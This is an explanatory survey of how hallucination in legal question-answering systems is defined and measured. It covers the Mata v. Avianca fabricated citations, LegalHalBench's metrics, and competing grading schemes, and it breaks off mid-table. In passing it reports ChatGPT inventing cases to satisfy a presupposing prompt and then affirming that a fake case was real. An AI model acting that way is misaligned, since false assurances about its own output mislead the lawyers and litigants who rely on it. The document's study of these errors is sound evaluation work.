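# Hallucination in Legal Question Answering: How It Is Measured and What Reduces It

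## What legal question-answering systems do and how they invent law

Legal question-answering systems take a question about the law in ordinary language and return an answer with the legal sources that support it. A tenant may ask how much notice a landlord has to give, or a lawyer may ask for court decisions that help a client's argument. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which and then writes its answer piece by piece. These systems include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and the research tools that legal publishers sell to law firms. Their answers usually read well, but some contain law that does not exist. This is commonly called hallucination, meaning content that a model states as law or legal fact but that is false, invented or not supported by the source given for it.

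### Statutes, cases and citations

An authority is a source that lawyers can cite for a legal proposition. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and its numbered articles or sections are provisions. A case is a dispute that a court has decided, and its holding is the court's ruling on the legal point at issue, which later courts may have to follow. US judges often summarize a holding in parentheses after naming a case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives the example "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store", where consideration means what each side gives in exchange under a contract.

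A legal citation tells readers where to find an authority. For example, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), is a decision that starts on page 217 of volume 516 of the United States Reports, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. The source must exist at the cited location and support the sentence that relies on it. Anyone can use a free site to check that the source exists there, but, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, checking that it supports the sentence requires reading the case carefully.

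### Why a model can cite a case that does not exist

The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It appeared in a brief for Roberto Mata, who had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research. The decision does not exist, though the citation has the right form and refers to a real series of reports (F.3d) and a real appeals court (the Eleventh Circuit). In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the citation led to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*, and that the docket number on the supposed opinion belonged to yet another.

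A model working from memory composes a citation from patterns in its training text rather than looking it up. It learns the form of a citation well because the form is very regular. It learns the numbers less well, because nobody could work out a volume or page from a case name such as *Varghese*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse arbitrary facts of this kind, with birthdays as their example. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, which is to sort a mixture of valid statements and random false ones, half of each. Their central result for a model fresh from its first stage of training is:

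error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible false ones) − δ

Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it tends to be small at that stage. For a citation the middle term is small too, since a case has one correct volume and page and thousands of wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true citations from false ones will therefore write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, the expected error rate is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

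Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing never lowers a score under that rule, so developers who tune a model for high scores also tune it to guess.

Kalai and colleagues did not study law, but findings from legal tests fit their account. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers, and marked a mention as hallucinated if its name or number was wrong or its quoted content contradicted the original. The annotator marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% for laws. One likely reason is that the main codes appear often in texts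 about law, while most court decisions appear rarely.

Better models have reduced hallucination, though not steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The study stops in late 2025, before the current generation of models. Its count also excludes real cases that a model describes wrongly, so each figure is a lower bound on hallucination.

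In closed-book answering, the model relies only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection of statutes or decisions and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages, so it can copy an article number instead of recalling it. But the search may return the wrong passage or a repealed one, and the model may misread a good passage or add something from memory. These errors can produce a misgrounded statement, which cites a real source that does not support it. Commercial legal tools that use retrieval have still hallucinated in tests.

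### Why "correct" and "incorrect" are too coarse

Suppose a passenger asks how long she has to sue an airline over an injury on an international flight, and a system returns this answer, invented here for illustration:

> You have two years from your arrival. Article 33 of the Montreal Convention sets this limit and provides that "no passenger may sue after the second anniversary of the flight". The US Supreme Court held in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), that courts cannot extend it.

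The conclusion is right, but the limit is in Article 35 of the treaty. Article 33 covers where a passenger may sue. The quoted words appear nowhere in the treaty. *Zicherman* is a real decision, but it concerned an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention, and held that relatives could not recover damages for loss of society after a death. The Court decided it three years before the Montreal Convention existed.

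A grader who looks only at the conclusion gives this answer full marks, while one who fails any answer containing an error gives it zero. An answer with the wrong deadline would also get zero, though that error could make the passenger lose her whole claim. A lawyer can't tell from either mark which sentence to correct.

Most later test sets address this problem by splitting the answer into claims, minimal statements that a reader can check one at a time.

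| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| The passenger has two years from arrival to sue | Yes |
| Article 33 of the Montreal Convention sets the limit | No, Article 35 does |
| The article contains the quoted words | No |
| *Zicherman* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217 | Yes |
| *Zicherman* held that courts cannot extend the limit | No |

Two of the answer's five claims hold up, so it scores 40% and its claim-level hallucination rate is 60%. An answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, so this answer would count in full. The same set of answers can therefore score quite well on one measure and very badly on the other.

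The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Their score is the share of facts in an answer that are supported, averaged over the prompts that the model did not decline. They scored facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. When humans did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those scores are now dated, but a more lasting finding is that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was supported.

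Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies meet these assumptions fairly well, but law often does not. Lawyers often dispute what a case supports, a wrong deadline matters far more than a wrong page number, and courts overrule one another. The score also does not penalize omissions, so an answer that leaves out a decisive exception to a rule can still reach 100%.

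Checking by hand is expensive. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check, and legal experts charge more than freelancers checking facts against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues therefore also used a language model as a checker, now called an LLM judge. The judge receives a claim, preferably with passages from the source, and returns "true" or "false". For the biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, human checkers found that 42.5% of the facts were supported. ChatGPT as judge put the figure at 82.1% without retrieved passages and 47.6% with them. Most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. The best judge for each model came within two percentage points of the human score, but many wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a close score does not show that a judge can reliably tell whether a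 particular case supports a particular sentence.

Researchers have since applied the approach to law. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), for instance, uses recent appellate decisions to test how well models detect hallucinated claims.

### Questions that assume something untrue

False-premise questions assume something untrue about the law, so they have no correct answer in the form the user expects. One example is "Which article of the Montreal Convention gives passengers five years to sue?" A good answer has to correct the assumption, but a system designed only to be helpful will supply an article number.

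Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT questions of this sort. He needed authority for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy stops the two-year limitation period from running, and he asked for "specific holdings in federal cases" where that had happened. The prompt presupposed that such cases existed. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". When the lawyer later asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it was.

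People without a lawyer are probably more exposed to invented law. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) observe that most legal test sets use questions that experts have tidied up, whereas people who represent themselves leave out facts and bring popular misconceptions about the law. Lou and Shin expect models to accept these misconceptions and build on them. They base this on research on court users and on models in general, and did not measure how often it happens in legal advice.

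Test designers can measure whether models accept a false premise by planting one in the question. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a closed-book test on Saudi data protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, includes trap questions to which the right answer is that no provision exists. Demir ran a related experiment with CaseHOLD, a set of US court excerpts in which a model has to pick the holding of a cited case from five candidates. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, and added a sixth option to every item, that none of the holdings applied. The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. They were mostly their makers' cheaper models and ran with little or no reasoning, so the range may overstate the problem for the strongest systems. The results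 do show that giving a model the option to reject every holding is not enough to ensure that it does so when none applies.

### What the court incidents can and cannot measure

Castel fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'". He did so in large part because they kept defending the fake cases after the court had asked for copies. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected similar decisions from around the world in a database. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

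The collection includes misrepresented cases as well as wholly invented ones. Even in *Mata*, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists seven misrepresented decisions and ten fabricated ones. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Such errors can survive a correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a new version of the brief. The new version removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

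A running total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. That may be right, but one cannot tell from the counts alone whether the decline comes from better models, more careful lawyers, or courts that no longer write about each incident.

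None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The count of errors is also incomplete. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It omits errors that both the other side and the judge missed, and a misdescribed real case is easier to miss than an invented one. Comparisons between groups fail for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of a British collection to people without lawyers, but warns that this does not establish that they make more errors than lawyers do. Measuring an error rate requires fixing the questions in advance and checking every answer, including those that look correct.

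## Kinds of legal error and rival definitions of hallucination

The error rate for legal answers depends on what graders count as an error. A narrow definition covers only authorities that do not exist, while a broad one covers any claim that the law does not support in the user's situation. Four published schemes define error differently, so the same answer can pass under one and fail under another.

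### LegalHalBench's five types

LegalHalBench is a set of 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, built it around five errors that language models often make:

- a wrong law name, such as "Air Protection Act" for the Clean Air Act
- a wrong number, such as Section 302 for Section 303
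- a fabricated provision, such as an article on data privacy in a law that has no such article
- a real but irrelevant provision, such as a road safety rule in an answer about inheritance
- advice that contradicts the law, such as a course of action that the law forbids.

A program can find wrong names, wrong numbers and fabricated provisions by comparing the answer with a database of statutes. Identifying irrelevant provisions and bad advice requires legal judgement, for which Hu and colleagues use an LLM judge. The types can overlap. If a model cites Article 15 of a law that has only 14 articles, one annotator may label the error a wrong number and another a fabricated provision.

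An irrelevant provision counts as hallucination here even if the model quotes it perfectly, which is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. The list is otherwise narrow. Four of the five types concern statutes and none is specific to court decisions, so a misdescribed holding has no obvious place. There is also no type for omissions. The automatic count of hallucinated statutes is narrower still, because it skips any citation that comes without the text of the provision, such as "under Article 15" with nothing quoted.

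### Correctness and groundedness

Commercial legal research tools attach sources to their answers, so a grader has to check both. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore grade each response on two scales, the first of which is correctness. A response is incorrect if it contains any false statement, a refusal if it gives no answer or an irrelevant one, and correct otherwise.

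Correct answers then get a second grade for groundedness. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and the system correctly answers yes. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. They count refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, because these assert nothing false.

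The detailed rubric marks an answer incorrect if it contains any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". When a question asks for a citation, an answer that leaves out the name of the court is also incorrect and can count as a hallucination. Other relevant omissions, such as a missing exception to a rule, make an answer only "partially correct", which the final count treats as correct.

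Legal publishers have used "hallucination" more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues quote one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another who meant answers that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true if every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked its tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet the publisher's standard.

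"Grounded" also has a rival meaning. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, by Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at Thomson Reuters (2024), defines an answer as grounded if the texts supplied to the model support it. One of its examples concerns the duty to keep documents that may be needed in a lawsuit. The grounded answer states that the duty ends when the dispute is resolved or the party no longer reasonably expects a lawsuit. The ungrounded answer replaces the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss. Trautmann and colleagues classify this as a procedural error. Their other five classes of error are factual inaccuracies, misread context, faulty reasoning, misattribution and wrong terminology.

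The two definitions give different results when the search returns the wrong text. If it returns a repealed statute and the model repeats it faithfully, the answer is grounded in the supplied text, but Magesh and colleagues would count it as hallucinated because they grade the search and the writing together. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs to know whether the answer is good law. A developer may prefer the narrower one because it shows whether the model or the search engine needs fixing.

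### Differences that a lawyer would accept

Two lawyers can write different but equally sound paragraphs on the same point. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, faced this problem in a task where a model writes the next paragraph of a US court opinion, given the preceding text and excerpts from the cases the paragraph should cite. Earlier scoring methods compared the model's paragraph with the judge's and marked it down for differing. Hou and colleagues call every such difference a gap and sort gaps into three groups.

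**Intrinsic gaps** are failures to follow the instructions or the preceding text. They include repetition, wrong citation format, informal style and wrong structure, such as ending the opinion too early.

**Citation content mismatches** include claims that the cited case does not support, citations that do not exist, and needed citations that are missing from the paragraph. They also include errors that start with a badly chosen excerpt.

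**Target mismatches** are acceptable differences in organization. For instance, a judge may cite three cases in a row for one point, while the model gives each case its own sentence.

Hou and colleagues treat intrinsic gaps and citation content mismatches as hallucinations. They consider a paragraph acceptable if it has no gaps or only target mismatches. Separating real errors from differences in presentation is sensible, but intrinsic gaps include faults that few lawyers would call hallucination, such as repetition, which makes a paragraph badly written but may not misstate the law.

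One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to decide whether a citation is misgrounded. A bankruptcy judge had cited three cases together without comment, and the model discussed each in turn. The annotators found only a target mismatch. But the model cited one of the cases, *In re Milford Common J.V. Trust*, for the point that bankruptcy does not alter a creditor's right to interest, while the excerpt from that case concerns a lender's right to collect rent from a mortgaged property. A stricter annotator could reasonably have called the citation misgrounded.

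### Legal warrant

The broadest of the four definitions comes from Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. By warrant they mean a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the type of user. A claim is warranted if the authority meets five conditions:

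- it exists
- it supports the claim
- it applies in that context
- it is current on the relevant date
- it has the legal status that the system gives it.

A source's legal status matters because a higher court's ruling can bind a lower court, whereas a dissent (the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result) is not binding.

Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, which would apply if the opponent were a private company. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as it is here. The answer is therefore wrong, even though it would pass a check that the cited rule exists and a check that the rule is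 on topic.

Taranukhin and Shwartz grade only consequential claims, which are those that could change what the user does. A stated deadline counts, but a remark that deadlines vary does not. Annotators give each claim one of seven labels for the authority's support: direct, inferential, partial, contradiction, no address (on topic but doesn't cover the point), out of scope or unsettled. These labels allow finer distinctions than the usual entailment, contradiction and neutral. In the 30-day answer, for example, the rule supports a narrower claim about ordinary civil cases, so it only partially supports the deadline given to this user.

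Claims also carry weights according to the harm an error could do:

weighted error = total weight of the unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims ÷ total weight of all the claims

Suppose an answer makes two claims, one about a deadline with weight 3 and one about background with weight 1. The error is 75% if only the deadline is wrong and 25% if only the background is wrong. An unweighted count would give 50% in both cases.

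A separate grade covers the choice of response. The system may answer, narrow the answer, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false premise, abstain, or combine several of these. Without this grade, a system could avoid every unsupported claim by refusing every question.

Taranukhin and Shwartz ran a small pilot that did not test any deployed model. They wrote six questions and three answers to each, which gave 18 answers and 42 pairs of claims and authorities. For each question, one answer applied a default rule or accepted the question's premise, one refused broadly, and one gave only what the law supported. The questions included the veteran's appeal, the same appeal against a private company, and one about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she joined the majority.

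None of the 18 answers named an invented source, and all were on topic. According to the labels published for each answer, 13 passed on warrant and only 7 on the choice of response. The five that failed on warrant were all default answers, and the only other default answer, about the private company, passed on everything. All six refusals passed on warrant but failed on response, because each withheld something useful that the system could safely have given.

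These results show that people can apply the labels, and that warrant differs from existence and topic. They do not measure how often real systems fail, because the researchers wrote the answers to produce such failures. The case for a new measure is weaker when warrant is compared with existing checks of support. For whole answers, warrant failed exactly where the label for ordinary sentence-level support was "partial" or "fail", so a strict support check that rejected partial support would have given the same 13 passes. Three of the six questions also resemble errors that Magesh and colleagues had already found and counted as hallucinations.

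### One answer under four schemes

A longer answer to the veteran, invented for illustration and shown below, makes the differences easier to see. The user has also asked the trial court for a new trial and is waiting for its decision.

> In a federal civil case, the notice of appeal is due within 30 days of judgment (Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A)). You must pay a filing fee with it (Rule 3(g)). If you file the notice while your motion for a new trial is pending, it has no effect and you must file another one (Rule 4(a)(4)). A late appeal can still go ahead if the judge gave you the wrong date, as the Supreme Court held in *Bowles v. Russell*, 551 U.S. 205 (2007).

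Each sentence contains a different error. The opening sentence omits the 60-day exception. There is no Rule 3(g), and the fee requirement is in Rule 3(e). Under an older version of Rule 4(a)(4), a notice filed too early had no effect, but since a 1993 amendment it takes effect once the court has decided the motion. The answer also presents the dissenters' view in *Bowles* as the holding. The majority held that a late appeal could not go ahead even though the judge had given the wrong deadline.

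| Error | Hu and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Taranukhin and Shwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted exception | Missed | Disputable | Caught only if the reference text cites the exception | Caught |
| Wrong rule number | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Repealed text | Caught if the database is up to date | Caught | Caught if the supplied text is up to date | Caught |
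| Dissent cited as the holding | Caught at most as bad advice | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The table applies the definitions rather than the automatic scores built on them. It also extends Hou and colleagues' scheme, designed for court opinions, to an answer with a reference text and supplied sources.

Magesh and colleagues would label the whole answer hallucinated for any one of the last three errors. If those were corrected, the label would be debatable. Their rubric counts an answer with an omission as partially correct, and therefore as correct. But it also calls an answer misgrounded if it relies on an inapplicable source, and the 30-day rule does not apply to this user. If the answer had begun "You have 30 days", that statement would be false. Either way, the veteran would be misled and might give up on day 40 with 20 days left.

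Hu and colleagues would miss the omission for a different reason. Advice to appeal within 30 days does not contradict a rule that allows 60, and the cited rule is relevant to the question.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The main advantage of a narrow definition is that a computer can apply it cheaply and consistently. When Hu and colleagues had three lawyers judge whether the cited statute was hallucinated in each of 100 samples, their automatic check agreed with the majority of the lawyers 98% of the time. The disadvantage is that a narrow definition misses real authorities cited for points they don't support. For example, Magesh and colleagues found that Thomson Reuters's Westlaw research tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held.

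A broad definition covers such errors but requires judgements that lawyers can dispute. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* objects more generally that calling something a hallucination assumes a set of accepted facts to compare it with, and that many legal tasks, including question answering, may have no single accepted answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that annotators should record the disagreement. Under their approach, a system would gain credit for telling the user that courts are divided and lose it for presenting one side as settled. They would also accept an argument for changing the law, even a losing one, if the system states the current law accurately, labels the argument as an argument and discloses authority against it.

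This is a good answer for questions where the sources visibly conflict, but it helps less when annotators disagree about what a single source supports, as they might over the rent case above.

The evidence on agreement between graders is limited. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person regrade 48 answers using only the written instructions. The new labels matched the old ones for 41 answers (85.4%) and differed for seven. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77, a respectable score for legal work. Magesh and colleagues also accept that groundedness may be a matter of degree. They marked citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, although such a case can still give a lawyer a place to start.

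Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their automatic scores with lawyers' ratings. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) was 0.82 for the relevance of statutes and 0.62 for the truthfulness of claims. These figures measure how well an LLM judge matches people rather than how well people match one another, so they cannot be compared directly with the 98% for hallucinated statutes. A broad definition plausibly lowers agreement, but none of these studies measured the effect by having the same annotators grade the same answers under a narrow and a broad definition.

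A more concrete difference is the expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a test set of 250 questions, and call this comparable to the more than 200 hours of professional review behind LegalHalBench. But LegalHalBench has 1,988 questions, so its review took about six minutes per question, against an estimated 30 to 60 minutes for theirs. The labeling also has to be repeated for every new system, because each one produces new answers. Language models could propose the labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm those for high-risk claims.

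Researchers can report invented authorities, unsupported claims and unsuitable responses as separate figures, as Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend, rather than choose one definition for everything. The check that takes the least work can then run on every answer, while lawyers review claims about deadlines, eligibility and other matters where an error does serious harm. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that the extra work is less urgent if warrant labels rarely change the ranking of systems or the diagnosis of their faults.

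### How the definition changes the rate

Hou and colleagues applied their categories to 500 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first three rows below all describe those paragraphs, and the last three all describe the same 18 answers from the warrant pilot.

| Texts | What counts as a failure | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o paragraphs | Any gap from the judge's paragraph | 96.3% |
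| GPT-4o paragraphs | Intrinsic gap or citation content mismatch | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o paragraphs | Citation content mismatch only | 61.5% |
| Warrant pilot | Invented source | 0% |
| Warrant pilot | Unwarranted claim | 28% |
| Warrant pilot | Unsuitable response | 61% |

The published hallucination rate for GPT-4o was 79.5%. About 18 percentage points of that come from paragraphs whose only hallucinations were intrinsic gaps, such as repetition or wrong format. Leaving those out to count only false or unsupported law gives a rate of 61.5%. Both rates are uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels, was 67% on just 20 test paragraphs. However, the rates are based on the same labels, so they differ only because they count different categories.

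The publishers' claims also depend on the definition of hallucination. LexisNexis counted broken links and advertised its citations as free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted false or misgrounded answers and found hallucinations in about one in six of the tool's answers.

LegalHalBench shows a similar contrast within a single test. Only 16.0% of the statutes that GPT-4o cited had the right name, number and text, and the rest counted as hallucinated. Yet the model's claims scored 9.3 out of 10 for truthfulness. The smaller GPT-4o mini got just 0.8% of its statutes right and still scored 8.9. These scores are high partly because the scale is lenient, giving 6 points to a claim that the law neither supports nor contradicts. But the models also gave advice that was broadly in line with the law while misquoting the provisions behind it. Such an answer might be acceptable to a user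 who only wants to know what to do, but a lawyer could not copy its citations into a brief.

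## LegalHalBench: its questions and its three scores

LegalHalBench gives answers three separate scores. The Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate (NHSR) measures whether the model quotes provisions correctly, Statute Relevance measures whether those provisions bear on the question, and Legal Claim Truthfulness measures whether the advice agrees with the law. A model such as GPT-4o can therefore score poorly on the statutes it cites but well on its claims. Hu and colleagues designed all three scores to be computed without human graders.

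### Where the questions come from

Each of the 1,988 items has a question, a reference answer and reference statutes, the provisions a good answer should rely on. The questions cover inheritance, marriage, road traffic, torts (wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone), property, lending and crime. Hu and colleagues picked these areas because they were common in an earlier collection of Chinese legal questions.

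| | Civil law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,384 | 604 |
| Different provisions | 750 | 85 |
| Source of the questions | Phone and online enquiries to a law firm | Court judgments |
| Source of the reference answers | GPT-4-turbo drafts that legal experts revised | The court's own reasoning and decision |

For the civil questions, Hu and colleagues removed enquiries shorter than 20 words and rephrased unclear ones. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, drafted the answers, and legal experts corrected them and supplied the statutes. These questions are closer to real requests for advice than exam questions are, but the rephrasing removes some of the vagueness that Lou and Shin expect will cause trouble for people without a lawyer.

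The criminal questions, by contrast, come from court judgments. A program splits each judgment into its standard parts, turns the defendant's details and the prosecution's account of the facts into a question, and uses the court's opinion and judgment as the answer. The model therefore has to work out what a court decided rather than advise a client. The criminal questions also draw on few provisions, with about seven questions per provision, compared with fewer than two in civil law. A model that has memorized a few dozen articles of the Criminal Law could do well on almost a third of the test. Hu and colleagues do not publish separate civil and criminal scores, so readers cannot tell whether this happens.

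The paper is inconsistent about where the reference answers to the criminal questions came from. According to the main text, they came from the judgments, but according to the appendix on costs, GPT-4-turbo answered all 1,988 questions for about $111, four lawyers revised the answers, and two senior lawyers did a final review. This matters little for the three hallucination scores, which compare a model's answer with statutes rather than with the reference answer.

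### How the statute rate works

In one example from the paper, a man learns six months into his marriage that his wife once had a sexually transmitted disease and had not told him. He asks whether he can have the marriage annulled. Article 1053 of China's Civil Code, the relevant provision, requires a person with a serious illness to disclose it before the marriage is registered. If they do not, the other spouse can ask a court for an annulment.

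In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini cited Article 1049 and quoted a rule about "significant misunderstanding" that the code does not contain. LexiLaw, a small Chinese model trained on legal texts, cited Article 1042 for an invented rule about curing the illness before the wedding, and wrongly concluded that an uncured illness rules out annulment. Both articles exist, so a check that only looked up the article numbers would have passed both citations. But Article 1049 is about registering a marriage, and Article 1042 forbids forced marriage, bigamy and domestic violence.

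NHSR is stricter, because it also compares the text. The appendix describes four steps:

1. **Extract the citations.** A program finds each provision in the answer and records the name of the law, the article number and the text given for it. If simple text patterns fail, a language model does the extraction. Citations that come without any text are dropped.
2. **Convert the texts to numbers.** SimBERT, a small language model for Chinese, turns each extracted text into a list of numbers, and does the same for every provision in a database of real statutes. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
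3. **Find the nearest real provision.** The program selects the real provision whose text is most similar to the extracted text. Hu and colleagues reason that even a garbled provision usually stays close in meaning to a real one.
4. **Compare the two by fixed rules.** The article number must be identical, the name must be on a list of accepted names for the law, and the text must match.

The score is the share of extracted citations that pass every comparison:

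NHSR = (1/N) × Σ I(name correct and number correct and text correct)

N is the number of extracted citations. I is 1 for a citation that is correct in all three respects and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers the husband with four citations, invented here for illustration.

| Citation in the answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1053, quoted in full | Correct | Name, number and text all match |
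| Civil Code, Article 1050, with the exact text of Article 1051 | Hallucinated | Wrong number |
| Civil Code, Article 1054, with an invented rule about property | Hallucinated | Wrong text |
| Civil Code, Article 1052, with no text | Dropped | Nothing to compare |

One of the three remaining citations is correct, so the NHSR is 33%. The dropped citation is to a real article, but the score would be the same if the model had instead cited Article 1999, which doesn't exist because the code has only 1,260 articles.

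### Statute relevance

The relevance score is meant to account for correctly quoted provisions that can be useless to the person asking and misquoted ones that can still point them in the right direction. A language model grades each cited provision from 0 to 10, using one of two prompts. According to the paper's text, the choice of prompt depends on whether the provision is hallucinated.

If the provision is not hallucinated, the judge scores it against the user's question. It gives 10 if the provision answers the question directly, 5 if it is somewhat related and gives the user some help, and 0 if it is unrelated or cannot answer the question. If the provision is hallucinated, the judge compares it with a reference statute. It gives 10 if the content falls within the statute and does not obviously contradict it, and 0 if the two are unrelated or obviously conflict. The final score is the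 average over all provisions.

GPT-4o mini's citation on annulment could score fairly well under the second prompt. The number is wrong and the wording invented, but the quoted rule does allow annulment where one spouse has concealed something important.

The average relevance score combines usefulness for the question and agreement with a reference text. More than 99% of GPT-4o mini's citations were hallucinated, compared with 84% of GPT-4o's, so almost all of GPT-4o mini's relevance score would come from the comparison with reference statutes. Two models' relevance scores may therefore differ partly because they were graded with different mixes of prompts.

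It is also not entirely clear which prompt is used when, because the paper prints the two prompts in the opposite order to the one its text describes. If the printed order is correct, the judge grades a hallucinated provision by whether it answers the question, so an invented provision that answered it perfectly would score 10.

### Legal claim truthfulness

For the third score, GPT-4-turbo compares the advice in an answer with the reference statute and gives a grade from 0 to 5. Hu and colleagues double the grade to put it on the same scale as relevance.

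| Relation between the advice and the statute | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The statute explicitly prohibits the advice | 0 | 0 |
| The advice partly contradicts the statute | 1 | 2 |
| The statute neither supports nor contradicts the advice | 3 | 6 |
| The statute supports it indirectly or mildly | 4 | 8 |
| The statute supports it directly, or the advice explicitly mentions the statute | 5 | 10 |

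The instructions do not describe a grade of 2. A more serious problem is that, under the last row, mentioning the statute is enough for full marks. Advice that names Article 1053 but misstates it fits both the top and bottom rows, so the judge has to choose between them.

Despite its name, the score seems to rate an answer's claims as a group, because the judge receives the answer's suggestions together, as "legal claims", and returns one number. If an answer gives three pieces of sound advice and one that the law forbids, the judge has to decide how much the bad one matters. Min and colleagues avoided this in *FActScore* by checking each fact separately.

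The middle of the scale affects the results most. Advice that the statute neither supports nor contradicts gets 6 out of 10, although it would count as a failure under a definition of hallucination that includes unsupported content. Two very different models could also get the same average. A model whose answers are directly supported 72.5% of the time and neutral 27.5% of the time would score 8.9. A model that gives directly supported advice 89% of the time and advice that the law prohibits 11% of the time would also score 8.9, but its users would be in much more danger. Publishing the share of answers at each grade would show the difference.

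### Scores of models from 2023 and 2024

The table shows the models that Hu and colleagues tested without further training or retrieved statutes. Most of them now have much stronger successors, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | NHSR | Relevance (0–10) | Truthfulness (0–10) |
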